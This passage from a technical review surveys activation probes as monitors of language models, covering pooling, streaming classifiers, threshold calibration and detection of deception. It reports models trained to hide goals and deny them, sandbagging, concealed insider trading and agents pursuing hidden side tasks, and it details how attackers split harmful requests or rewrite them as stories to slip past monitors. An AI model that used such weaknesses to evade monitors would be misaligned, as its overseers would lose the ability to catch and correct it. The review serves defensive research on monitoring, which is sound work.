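The best pooling rule depends partly on how the evidence is spread across the tokens. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean, softmax and attention pooling worked best for high-stakes conversations, and suggest that judging the stakes often requires the context of the whole conversation. By contrast, when a request for exploit code is buried in a repository, nearly all the evidence is in one place.

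The pooling rule used in training also matters. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions to the last token's activation and then scored texts by the maximum over all tokens. Maximum scoring had a lower AUROC than last-token scoring in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10, while averaging over the tokens made little difference. The drop is unsurprising because training did nothing to keep the scores of earlier tokens low. Maximum pooling might still work with a direction fitted for it.

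### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

The most informative test of pooling on very long prompts comes from Kramár and colleagues, who built monitors that detect cyber-attacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the monitors on 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. They included no long prompts because the activations of million-token prompts would not fit in the training hardware's memory.

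For each architecture, they trained 100 probes from different random starts and kept the one with the lowest error on a validation set. They also used that set to choose the threshold, under a rule that gave the heaviest penalty to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The ordinary prompts in the validation set were unrelated to coding, whereas those in the test set were all about coding.

To make long test prompts, they surrounded coding requests with public code repositories until the prompt was close to Gemini's context limit. The harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. For the attacks, they put a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. They discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the same requests also appeared in the training data of short prompts.

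The mean is almost useless for a prompt this long. With the scores from the earlier example, a harmful passage of 100 tokens would raise the mean score of a 900,000-token prompt by less than 0.001.

The table gives the main results. The last column is a weighted average of nine error rates, including five that are not shown here.

| Monitor | FPR, short ordinary prompts | FPR, long harmless prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
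|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
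| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 0.5% | 1.85% | 8.12% | 1.73% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 3.71% |

The pattern closely matches the small example. The mean probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks and plain attention missed 87.88%, although both caught most of the short ones. The EMA probe missed only 1.73% of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 13.55% of the long harmless prompts. The selected rolling attention probe missed 3.03% and raised false alarms on 1.23%.

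The evidence for a difference in false alarms is much stronger than the evidence for a difference in misses. On the 812 long harmless prompts, the EMA probe raised 110 false alarms and the rolling attention probe raised 10. Both probes' miss rates are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks. If the set was that size, the EMA probe missed four attacks and the rolling attention probe missed seven, too small a difference to rank them by misses.

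The EMA's poor result on long prompts may also be specific to this implementation. Kramár and colleagues' formula averages raw scores with α = 0.5, the version in which one stray token raised an alarm in the example. Squeezing the scores first, as in the original, might have prevented some of the 110 false alarms.

Both linear probes may have been poorly trained. On a set of public classification tasks, a linear probe trained with the same infrastructure had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Better training might narrow the gap on short attacks, but it would probably not make mean pooling work on long ones, since the attention probe, which did not have this problem, also failed on them.

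Using MultiMax in training as well as scoring greatly changed the false positive rate. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention pooling and scored it with MultiMax, and it flagged 43.97% of the long harmless prompts. Training with MultiMax reduced this to 7.76%, but a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14%. MultiMax probes also varied a lot with the random initialization, so these figures are less stable than the others in the table.

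Training on long prompts solves the problem more directly. It cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, so the architecture can handle them, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The best argument for the rolling attention probe is that it gets most of the benefit without training on long prompts.

The AlphaEvolve row comes from an automated search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the code of an attention probe and kept the versions that did well. After about 2,500 candidates, the search produced a design that takes the maximum and the minimum of several learned values over all tokens, rediscovering much of MultiMax. Its result on long prompts is a less strict test than the other results because feedback on some long prompts helped guide the search.

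In the results table published by Kramár and colleagues, the rolling attention probe with MultiMax scoring beats only one of the language models, Flash Lite. The probe's weighted error is 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet Kramár and colleagues write, even in the latest version of their paper, that the probe outperforms all the language models. Applying the published weights to the published error rates also gives different weighted errors, about 3.1% instead of 2.04% for Flash and about 4.2% instead of 2.64% for the selected probe. Flash has the lowest error on either calculation.

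The ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. In an appendix that gives them a fifth of the weight they have in the main table, the selected probe has an error of 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. The MultiMax-scored variant, at 0.95%, still doesn't beat Pro. Overall, the best probes come close to the larger Gemini models at a tiny fraction of the cost. The order among the best probes is also uncertain, since the selected probe beat the AlphaEvolve design in only 51% of resampled comparisons.

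Other weaknesses remain after pooling. The selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42.46% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% and 20.65%, respectively. The EMA probe caught more of both kinds than the selected probe or Gemini, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

The long attacks were an easy case for a window in one respect, because each contained the whole harmful request in one block. An attacker could instead split the request into pieces.

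### Scoring an answer as it appears

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so if a monitor waits until the end to score it, the user can read everything first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

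They monitor the answer partly because attackers can split a harmful request into pieces. They describe attackers who hid a harmful question in a codebase by having each function return one word of it, then asked the model to put the words together. A classifier that reads only the prompt can miss such attacks, which often became detectable once the model started to answer.

Stopping at the first score above the threshold amounts to maximum pooling, because the monitor flags an exchange if its highest score exceeds the threshold, regardless of what follows. A single misleadingly high score can therefore cut off a harmless answer, so the scores need smoothing.

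Smoothing is cheap to do token by token. An EMA needs only its previous value, and a rolling mean needs the last k scores. Attention looks harder, because the weights of all earlier tokens change whenever a new one arrives, but Kramár and colleagues show that two stored numbers per head are enough. One is the sum of the weights so far, Z, and the other is the current average, A. For each new token, with activation h, the monitor computes

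Z ← Z + exp(q·h)

A ← A + (exp(q·h)/Z)(v·h − A)

The result equals the attention average over all tokens so far, and the total work grows linearly with the length of the text. The rolling version also stores the last ten tokens' values and the highest window value so far. Kramár and colleagues only propose this algorithm, since they tested their probes on prompts and not on answers as the model generated them.

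Cunningham, Wei and colleagues build the smoothing into training. They replace each token's raw score by a mean over the last 16 tokens:

zₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅)/16

The probe then learns weights that produce a sustained rise in its score on harmful content. The deployed probe uses an exponential moving average (EMA) instead, which is simpler because it stores one number rather than 16.

Their other change concerns the labels. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe scores every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and one later turns harmful. The paragraph then appears once labelled "target" and once labelled "harmless". If every token counts equally, the ordinary logistic loss pushes the predicted probability for that paragraph towards 0.5, even though the paragraph is harmless.

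To avoid this, they weight the loss at each token by how suspicious the probe already finds it:

L = Σₜ cₜ log(1 + exp(−y·zₜ)),  where cₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ/τ)

Here y is +1 for a harmful exchange and −1 for a harmless one, the sums start at the first token with a full window, and the experiments use τ = 1. Suppose that in a harmful exchange the smoothed score is −4 on the opening paragraph and +5 on the harmful part. A token in the opening then has about 1/8,100 of the weight of a token in the harmful part, so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss.

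In a harmless exchange, the same weights make the loss large if even one position scores high. If one position reaches +5 and 100 others stay at −4, the high one gets about 99% of the weight, and the loss for the whole exchange is close to 5. This suits a monitor that can stop an answer, because a single false alarm would cut off the rest of it. Weighting by the absolute value of the score would not work, because it would penalise the probe for confidently scoring the opening as harmless.

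The weighted loss has a formula similar to that of softmax pooling, which combines the token scores into one score for the text. But the weighted loss keeps the token scores separate and changes only how much each one counts in training, so the finished probe has a usable score at every position.

The team tested these choices on a probe for Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract harmful information. They set each threshold so that the monitor would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Then they measured how often a harmful answer got through without an alarm at any point:

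- **Smoothing and weighting.** Probes trained with neither let the most attacks through. Either change helped on its own, and the two together worked best.
- **Window size.** A window of about 16 tokens was best. No smoothing was worse, and so was too much of it.
- **Other losses.** One alternative trained the probe on the highest probability reached so far, which matches how the monitor works in use. It did worse, and so did a version that moved gradually from ordinary probabilities to this maximum. A likely reason for the first result is that only the highest-scoring position affects the weights at each training step.
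- **Layers.** The default probe joined the activations of all layers and let about 1.4% of attacks through. Every smaller selection of layers was worse.

The result on layers goes against the common practice of using a single layer. Overfitting was probably less likely here because the team had a large synthetic dataset. They used about a quarter of it and found that more examples did not help.

These tests support combining smoothing with weighted loss for ordinary conversations, but they don't show whether the combination works on very long contexts, because the team cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues' long prompts are about 50 times as long, so a harmless text of that length would give a 16-token window some 50 times as many chances to produce a false alarm.

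## What probes have been shown to detect

A high AUROC shows that a probe can separate two sets of texts, but a classifier that reads only the words might do so just as well. Studies that ran both on the same items are therefore the most useful to an operator deciding whether to build a probe. The text classifiers in those studies range from word counts to some of the largest language models.

### High-stakes prompts

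McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes for high-stakes conversations on activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. All the training texts were synthetic, while the six test sets came from other projects:

| Test set | Content | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations between people and an assistant | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful output | 1,513 |
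| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations that involve tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical texts | 604 |
| Mental Health | Texts about mental health | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Medical dialogues | 86 |

Half the items in each set are high-stakes. MTS Dialog therefore has only 43 low-stakes items, so a single false alarm puts the FPR above 2%. The larger sets give a much better estimate of a probe's performance at an FPR of 1%.

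Attention, softmax and mean pooling performed best. Attention led on the development data, and softmax was slightly ahead on the test sets, with the mean close behind. Reading only the last token worked poorly throughout, and the two rules based on a maximum came close to the best rules only on the MTS data. With fewer than 100 training examples, the mean was the best choice.

The team compared the probes with prompted and fine-tuned language-model classifiers. For the prompted classifiers, they gave a model the conversation and compared the probabilities it assigned to two continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one calling it low-stakes. For the fine-tuned classifiers, they replaced a model's output layer with a classifier and trained the whole model on the same synthetic data as the probes.

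The probes had a higher AUROC than the one-billion-parameter models, both versions of Gemma-12B and the prompted Llama-8B. They had a lower AUROC than the prompted Gemma-27B and Llama-70B and the fine-tuned Llama-8B. At a false positive rate of 1%, the prompted Llama-8B also did better than the probes. At that rate, the best probe caught about 43% of cases and the best language model about 55%.

When the team trained the probes further on labelled examples from the test sources, the probes' mean AUROC rose above that of the prompted Llama-70B. The team did not train the fine-tuned language models on these examples, so the experiment can't show that probes benefit more from them than those models do.

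The remaining errors suggest that the probe's score depends partly on the tone of a text. The probe tended to miss unethical requests phrased in ethical language, such as "responsible money laundering". It also gave a request for instructions on harassing people a lower score when that request came after one for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

On the same benchmark, Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a classifier that uses only the words of the text. Its AUROC was 0.940, against 0.945 for a probe and 0.957 for the two combined, which raises doubts about how much the AUROC means here. At thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%, the word classifier caught 38% of the high-stakes items, the probe 50% and the combination 64%. The probe's lead over the word classifier could be due to chance, but the combination's lead is too large for that. The activations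 therefore contained useful information that the word classifier missed, although the AUROCs barely differed.

The result also depends on how one builds the probe. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with part of the same synthetic data, and their best probe reached 0.774 on the Anthropic conversations, where McKenzie and colleagues had reached about 0.96. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that the gap is due to their smaller model. But McKenzie and colleagues' probe did only slightly worse on a small model, with an AUROC of 0.887 at 8 billion parameters and 0.916 at 70 billion. Size therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap, although these AUROC figures are not specific to the Anthropic conversations.

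### Deceptive answers

Later work on deception builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. According to Bajwa and Poesio, who later copied the training design, the team trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive. The team then tested the probes in more realistic situations, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests.

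They also tested whether the probes could separate deceptive responses from text unrelated to deception. This is closer to a monitor's job than separating lies from honest answers in the same scenario, because most traffic is unrelated to deception. Logistic regression did best on this task, while the methods were about equally good at separating deceptive from honest responses.

Bajwa and Poesio's results on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B show how much depends on the kind of deception. They used two unfamiliar test sets:

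- **AI Liar.** The honest and deceptive versions contain exactly the same question and answer. Only the system prompt, the operator's instructions at the start of the conversation, makes the answer deceptive. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.992.
- **Roleplaying.** The system prompt gives the model a character with a reason to lie, and the honest and deceptive versions have different answers. The best probe reached only 0.706, while the Apollo team's probe on the 70-billion-parameter model had reached 0.964.

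The training pairs resemble AI Liar because only the system prompt differs in both. The small model's probe may therefore have learned to recognise a deceptive set-up, which helps little when the set-up is the same and only the answer changes.

Nguyen and colleagues applied their probe for test-like prompts to these deception datasets. It classified 100% of the insider-trading items, 94% of the underperformance items and 81% of the roleplaying items as tests, but only 37% of the AI Liar items. In some datasets, scripted conversations with a deceptive action also tended to look more test-like than honest ones. A deception probe could therefore separate the two by how test-like they look, without detecting deception.

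Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how well detectors generalize to new kinds of lies. Using four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, they trained small nonlinear neural networks on the text and the activations. In the training data, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive.

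With the most data and full access to the activations, the detectors' average AUROC was 0.99 on new examples of the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. They did worst when models gave a different answer under pressure from the one they gave in neutral conditions, with an AUROC of 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Beyond about 560 training transcripts, adding more transcripts of the original kind usually made the detectors worse at recognising other lies.

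In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used far more varied data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They labelled each transcript by whether the model's last statement contradicted something established earlier, such as the result of a tool. To evaluate a probe, they usually appended a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and scored the conversation twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The final score is the difference between the two, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out.

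The team then used the probes to monitor AI agents, which work through a task by calling tools. Some agents were also told to carry out a hidden side task, and the monitor had to flag the steps that served it. On SHADE-Arena, one set of these scenarios, the best probe on the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. At an FPR of 1%, with each threshold set on the test steps, the probe's detection rate for side-task steps was at least 25 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

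The text monitor was at a disadvantage in that comparison because it had no access to the agent's system prompt or reasoning. The probe used the agent's own activations, so it may have picked up traces of an instruction that was missing from the text monitor's input.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes kept improving as training data increased up to the full set, whereas Goyal and colleagues' detectors often got worse on new kinds of lie as data was added. Variety probably explains the difference, because Hollinsworth and colleagues drew equally on all 28 sources at every size, while Goyal and colleagues added more data of a single kind.

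The strongest probes in *Telling FIBS* are nonlinear. One is a small transformer with about seven million parameters that reads several layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. On most of the larger models, an average of six linear probes came within 0.05 AUROC of the small transformer. With Kimi K3 as the agent, however, the linear average reached 0.89 and the small transformer reached 0.98.

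### Behaviour still to come

Probes can accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request before it starts to answer. Gao tested a probe on Llama-3.2-3B against a text classifier that combined the words of the request with three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 762 held-out requests, the probe had an AUROC of 0.942 and the text classifier 0.907. At thresholds set to target a 5% FPR, the probe caught 71% of the refusals and the text classifier 62%, with fewer false alarms from the probe.

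The probe has an advantage here because whether Llama-3.2-3B refuses a borderline request depends on how Meta trained it, and the Qwen model's prediction is based only on the request. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of models that refuse too readily, also uses a probe to separate refusal from compliance before the model replies, from only the activations at the last token of the prompt.

Gao found no clear advantage for probes over text classifiers in predicting what agents will do. In one experiment, an attacker had planted an instruction in a tool's output, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow it. The probe's AUROC was 0.803 and the text classifier's was 0.786, but the text classifier had done slightly better in cross-validation on the training data. In a second experiment, the monitor had to predict whether a browser agent would fail its task. The probe scored 0.874 and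 the text classifier 0.850, and adding activations to the text gave a gain small enough to be due to chance.

Activations contain less information about a decision that the model has not yet made. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would decide to intervene, and compared them with a classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt. The probes were only modestly better before the model had reasoned but much better afterwards, which suggests that the model worked out most of the decision during its reasoning. This agrees with Kortukov and colleagues' finding that the same prompt often leads to different outcomes.

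The meaning of a correctness probe's score depends on when the probe reads the activations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), the standard probes for trivia questions average the activations over the answer's tokens, so they classify an answer that already exists. A good score on this task is little evidence that a probe could have predicted the mistake from the question, which is the task on which Ashok and May's probes failed.

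The evidence that probes can detect evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, is weaker than the first results suggested. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on six datasets, and the best probe from each dataset had an AUROC between 0.642 and 0.829. Devbunova later showed that such a probe can depend heavily on the format of benchmark questions.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests probes on the harder task of predicting a marker of awareness that the model does not put into words. The best of ten probes, which read the activations just before the model began to reason, had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and its results on two of them were compatible with guessing. Probes built from contrasting pairs of prompts had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these reached 0.931 on a single benchmark,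 so a test on that benchmark alone would have made it look excellent.

The layer at which a probe works can also hint at what it has learned. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that probes on five of six models best separated tests from ordinary use in the middle or later layers. On the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the last-token probe worked only in the first few layers. Early layers have done little processing, so that probe may have relied on the wording of the prompt.

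### Whether activations reveal what the text does not

One argument for probes is that they can detect things that no reader of the text could. For lies, the argument runs as follows:

1. Two models can give the same answer to the same question, with one of them lying and the other not.
2. The activations of the lying model reflect the fact that the statement conflicts with what the model has learned.
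3. This trace looks similar enough across situations for a probe to learn it from cases in which the truth is known.
4. A probe can therefore catch lies that leave no sign in the text.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this argument on eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. In one comparison, two versions denied having the same goal, but only one had it. Their denials look the same, so a classifier that sees only the denials has to guess. The team's small transformer probe separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995, which supports the first two premises. The result also supports the third, because the probe's training data consisted mainly of lies that are evident from the text alone.

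The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight versions, between 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform in mathematics. The second premise can fail, because training a model to behave in a certain way doesn't guarantee that its activations will mark a denial as false. For example, one version recommended a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers at an FPR of 2%, but flagged only 2% of its denials when free users asked about the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to free users.

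The main objection is that an activation is a fixed function of the input. Let X be everything the model has read, f the computation up to the chosen layer, and A = f(X) the activations. For any property Y that one wants to detect, Gao shows that

I(Y; A | X) = 0

The activations A give no further information about Y to someone who already knows the input text X, because A is a function f(X) of that text. Any detection rule g(A) can be rewritten as g(f(X)), which uses only the text, so a perfect reader of the full input could do at least as well as any probe.

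The hidden goals do not contradict this result, because f depends on the model's weights, θ. The activations are f(X, θ), so they can contain information about θ that the text X does not. In the comparison between two versions of Qwen, the text was the same and the weights differed. When an operator monitors a single model, θ is fixed and the objection applies again. But the objection then assumes a reader who knows exactly how that model's weights process every text, which no ordinary text classifier does.

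One can also get at the information in the weights by asking the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question about truthfulness and compared the probabilities that the model gave to an admission and a denial. On the hidden goals, this self-report had a median AUROC of 0.913, about the same as the probe's 0.908. For one-word replies the self-report is itself a kind of linear probe:

log p(No) − log p(Yes) = (u_No − u_Yes)·h

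Here h is the final activation after the model's last rescaling step, and u_No and u_Yes are the output weights for the two words. The direction comes from the model itself and needs no labelled data. These results are therefore stronger evidence for the value of access to the model's internals than for the value of training a separate probe, although the best trained probes beat the self-report at an FPR of 1% on the agents' side tasks.

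Even when the text contains the answer, the available readers may miss it. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China about politically sensitive subjects, and their probes separated false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers from their text, so a reader with the right knowledge could spot the falsehoods. The probe would still be useful to an operator who has only models with the same censorship, which was the case that concerned the team.

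Probes may also need fewer examples than text classifiers. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, 100 transcripts with one layer of activations gave an average AUROC of 0.92, while 3,000 transcripts without activations gave 0.90. But the text input consisted of compressed word counts and left out the system prompt, which contained the instruction to lie. In addition, the lies were wrong answers about whether simple statements are true, so a language model that knew the facts could have caught many of them from the reply. The experiment therefore shows that using activations works better than a weak text classifier, but it doesn't show how many examples a good text classifier would need.

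The studies differ greatly in how hard they make the comparison:

| Study | Target | Text comparator | Outcome for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes conversations | Language models of up to 70 billion parameters | Behind the best until it gets labelled examples from the test sources |
| Kramár and colleagues | Requests for help with cyber attacks | Gemini 2.5 models | Close to the larger ones |
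| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Hidden side tasks of agents | Large language models without the system prompt or reasoning | Ahead at an FPR of 1% |
| Gao | Refusal | Words and forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter model | Ahead |
| Gao | Planted instructions | Words, metadata and forecasts by the same model | No clear difference |
| Goyal and colleagues | Lies | Compressed word counts without the system prompt | Ahead of a weak comparator |
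| *Why2Speak* | Decision to intervene | Word frequencies | Ahead of a weak comparator |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Test-like prompts | Prompt length and special characters | Ahead of a very weak comparator |

The first five rows use capable language models. Among these, probes clearly won only where they had more information than the comparator. In the side-task experiment, the text monitors lacked part of the agent's context, and for refusal, the comparator had no access to the weights that decide the outcome. When a strong comparator sees the same text and the target does not depend on the particular model, probes have so far done about as well or somewhat worse.

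A probe can be worth running even when it is no more accurate than a text comparator, because it can add little delay. On a seven-billion-parameter model, Gao found that capturing one layer's activations added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight. These measurements exclude the probe's own weighted sum. Matching the text comparator's forecasts would have required running a model twice the size of the monitored model.

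## Choosing the threshold

Once a probe's weights and pooling rule are fixed, the threshold alone determines how many harmless texts the probe flags and how many targets it misses. Operators usually start with a limit on errors, such as refusing at most one harmless conversation in a thousand, and use held-out texts to find a threshold that meets it.

### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" usually refers to two different tasks, and a monitor can succeed at either one while failing at the other. Probability calibration, the aim of Platt scaling, means adjusting the scores so that they can be read as probabilities. Threshold calibration means choosing the cut-off that keeps errors within a set limit.

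A simulation by Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, provides a convenient example. Harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0, target scores follow one with mean 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. The exact probability that an item with score x is a target is then

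p = 1/(1 + exp(−(2x − 2)))

Although these probabilities are perfectly calibrated, a threshold of p = 0.5 (x = 1) gives an FPR of 15.9%. Lowering the FPR to 1% requires raising the threshold to p = 0.93 (x = 2.33), which reduces the TPR from 84% to 37%.

Now suppose that only ten items in a million are targets. The correct probability becomes

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(2x − 2 − 11.5)))

and p = 0.5 corresponds to x = 6.76, a score that only about one target in a million exceeds. The threshold for an FPR of 1% is still x = 2.33, but the probability at that score is now 0.00014. A cut-off of 0.5 is therefore far too lenient for a 1% budget in the first case and catches almost nothing in the second, although the probabilities are exactly right both times.

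A cut-off of 0.5 minimises cost only if the probabilities are correct for the live traffic and a miss costs the same as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs c_F and a miss costs c_M, the cheapest policy is to raise an alarm when

p > c_F/(c_F + c_M)

If a miss is 10,000 times as costly as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 0.0001.

An operator can choose a good threshold even if the probe's scores aren't probabilities. A difference-of-means probe may give scores between −40 and 300, and the operator can set the threshold so that 1% of harmless texts exceed it. Applying any strictly increasing function to both the scores and the threshold leaves the same texts triggering alarms.

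For the same reason, better-calibrated probabilities can't correct a badly placed threshold. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing. They chose a threshold on validation data, aiming for an FPR of 1%, but the FPR on the test emails was 4.0%. They then recalibrated the scores with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant, and with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. Both methods produced exactly the same alarms as before, so the FPR stayed at 4.0%.

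The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, so such a large overshoot is unlikely to be due to chance. Tied scores may have contributed, because Claude used only 11 different scores and a threshold has to put all emails with the same score on one side. Linear probes rarely produce ties in their raw scores, but squeezing the scores into the range 0 to 1 and storing them at low precision can create ties at the top, because many high scores then round to exactly 1.

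McKenzie and colleagues also avoided relying on 0.5. Their probes' probabilities were imperfectly calibrated, so to find the conversations a probe was least certain about, they took those with scores closest to the median.

### Taking a quantile of harmless scores

The simplest rule uses only harmless texts. Given their scores s₁ to sₙ and a budget α, it takes the lowest threshold that keeps the observed FPR within the budget:

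t = min { t : (number of sᵢ above t)/n ≤ α }

With 10,000 harmless conversations and a budget of 0.1%, the threshold is the 11th-highest score, which leaves ten conversations above it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This let them compare probes with language models, even though their scores are on different scales.

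The rule needs no examples of attacks, which is useful because attacks are scarce and new ones may look different from old ones. But it doesn't account for how many targets the monitor catches. If a probe can't separate the classes, a threshold set with a 0.1% budget catches about 0.1% of targets.

The texts labeled harmless in the calibration set also have to be labeled correctly. If one conversation in a thousand is actually a target and gets a very high score, these mislabeled conversations can use up the entire 0.1% budget. The threshold is then too high, and the monitor misses more targets than necessary.

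### Weighing false alarms against misses

Operators who have labelled targets as well can minimise a weighted error:

L(t) = (w_F·FPR(t) + w_M·FNR(t))/(w_F + w_M)

FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of targets missed. For the example probe from the first section, which had three possible thresholds, different weights lead to different choices:

| Threshold | FPR | FNR | Error, equal weights | Error, false alarms weighted 10 to 1 | Error, misses weighted 10 to 1 |
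|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 60% | 30.5% | **6.4%** | 54.6% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 25% | **17.5%** | 11.4% | 23.6% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 36.8% | **8.2%** |

Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to misses, and 2 to false alarms on hard harmless cases, such as a question about how a past security breach worked. They chose these weights because attacks are very rare and a monitor should almost never flag an ordinary prompt, while an occasional alarm on a legitimate security question is acceptable.

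The weight of 2 did not affect the thresholds, because the validation set used to choose them contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. The choice therefore depended only on the ratio of 50 to 5. Hard harmless cases counted only in the final test score.

One can translate these weights into costs. If a share π of the traffic consists of attacks, the expected cost per exchange is

(1 − π)·c_F·FPR + π·c_M·FNR

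The weights therefore match the costs when w_F/w_M = (1 − π)c_F/(πc_M). If ten exchanges in a million are attacks, setting w_F/w_M to 10 implies that one missed attack is as bad as about 10,000 false alarms. If one exchange in a thousand is an attack, the same ratio implies that a miss is only as bad as about 100 false alarms. It is therefore hard to justify the weights without an estimate of how common attacks are.

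In an earlier version of their work, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1. They changed it because the probes missed too many attacks, and published both sets of results:

| Probe | FPR, ordinary short prompts (miss weight 5 → 1) | Short attacks missed (miss weight 5 → 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% → 0.06% | 13.69% → 29.93% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.7% → 0.21% | 8.58% → 16.71% |
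| AlphaEvolve | 0.1% → 0.05% | 9.74% → 23.67% |

With the lower weight, the mean probe raised about one-seventeenth as many false alarms and missed more than twice as many attacks. The threshold may not account for all of the difference, because the same weighted error also determined which of 100 training runs were kept.

The weighted rule does not cap false alarms, so probes end up with different false positive rates (FPRs). This makes it harder to tell whether one probe is better than another or only stricter. Kramár and colleagues also tried fixed limits on the FPR, but found the resulting metric confusing because it jumped whenever a probe crossed a limit.

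The rule also depends on the attacks in the validation set. If they are easier to detect than real ones, raising the threshold appears to cause few missed attacks, and the final threshold will be too high to catch subtle ones. Setting the threshold at a quantile of the scores on harmless inputs avoids this problem.

### Bounding the true false positive rate

A threshold with an observed FPR of 1% on the calibration set can have a true FPR above 1%. Tong and colleagues drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each from the two normal distributions described above and, on each dataset, chose the lowest threshold whose observed FPR was at most 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation did no better. A calibration set is about as likely to contain too few high-scoring harmless items as too many, so a threshold set at the plain quantile exceeds the FPR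 budget about half the time.

Their remedy comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, which minimises misses subject to a limit on false alarms. It uses an order statistic, meaning a score chosen by its rank, and picks a rank strict enough to make an overshoot unlikely. The argument has four steps:

1. Let q be the score that a share α of all harmless traffic exceeds. The true FPR is above α only if the threshold is below q.
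2. Set the threshold at the r-th highest of n harmless calibration scores. It is below q only if fewer than r of those scores exceed q.
3. Each calibration score exceeds q with probability α. If the items are independent, the number that do so follows a binomial distribution, and therefore

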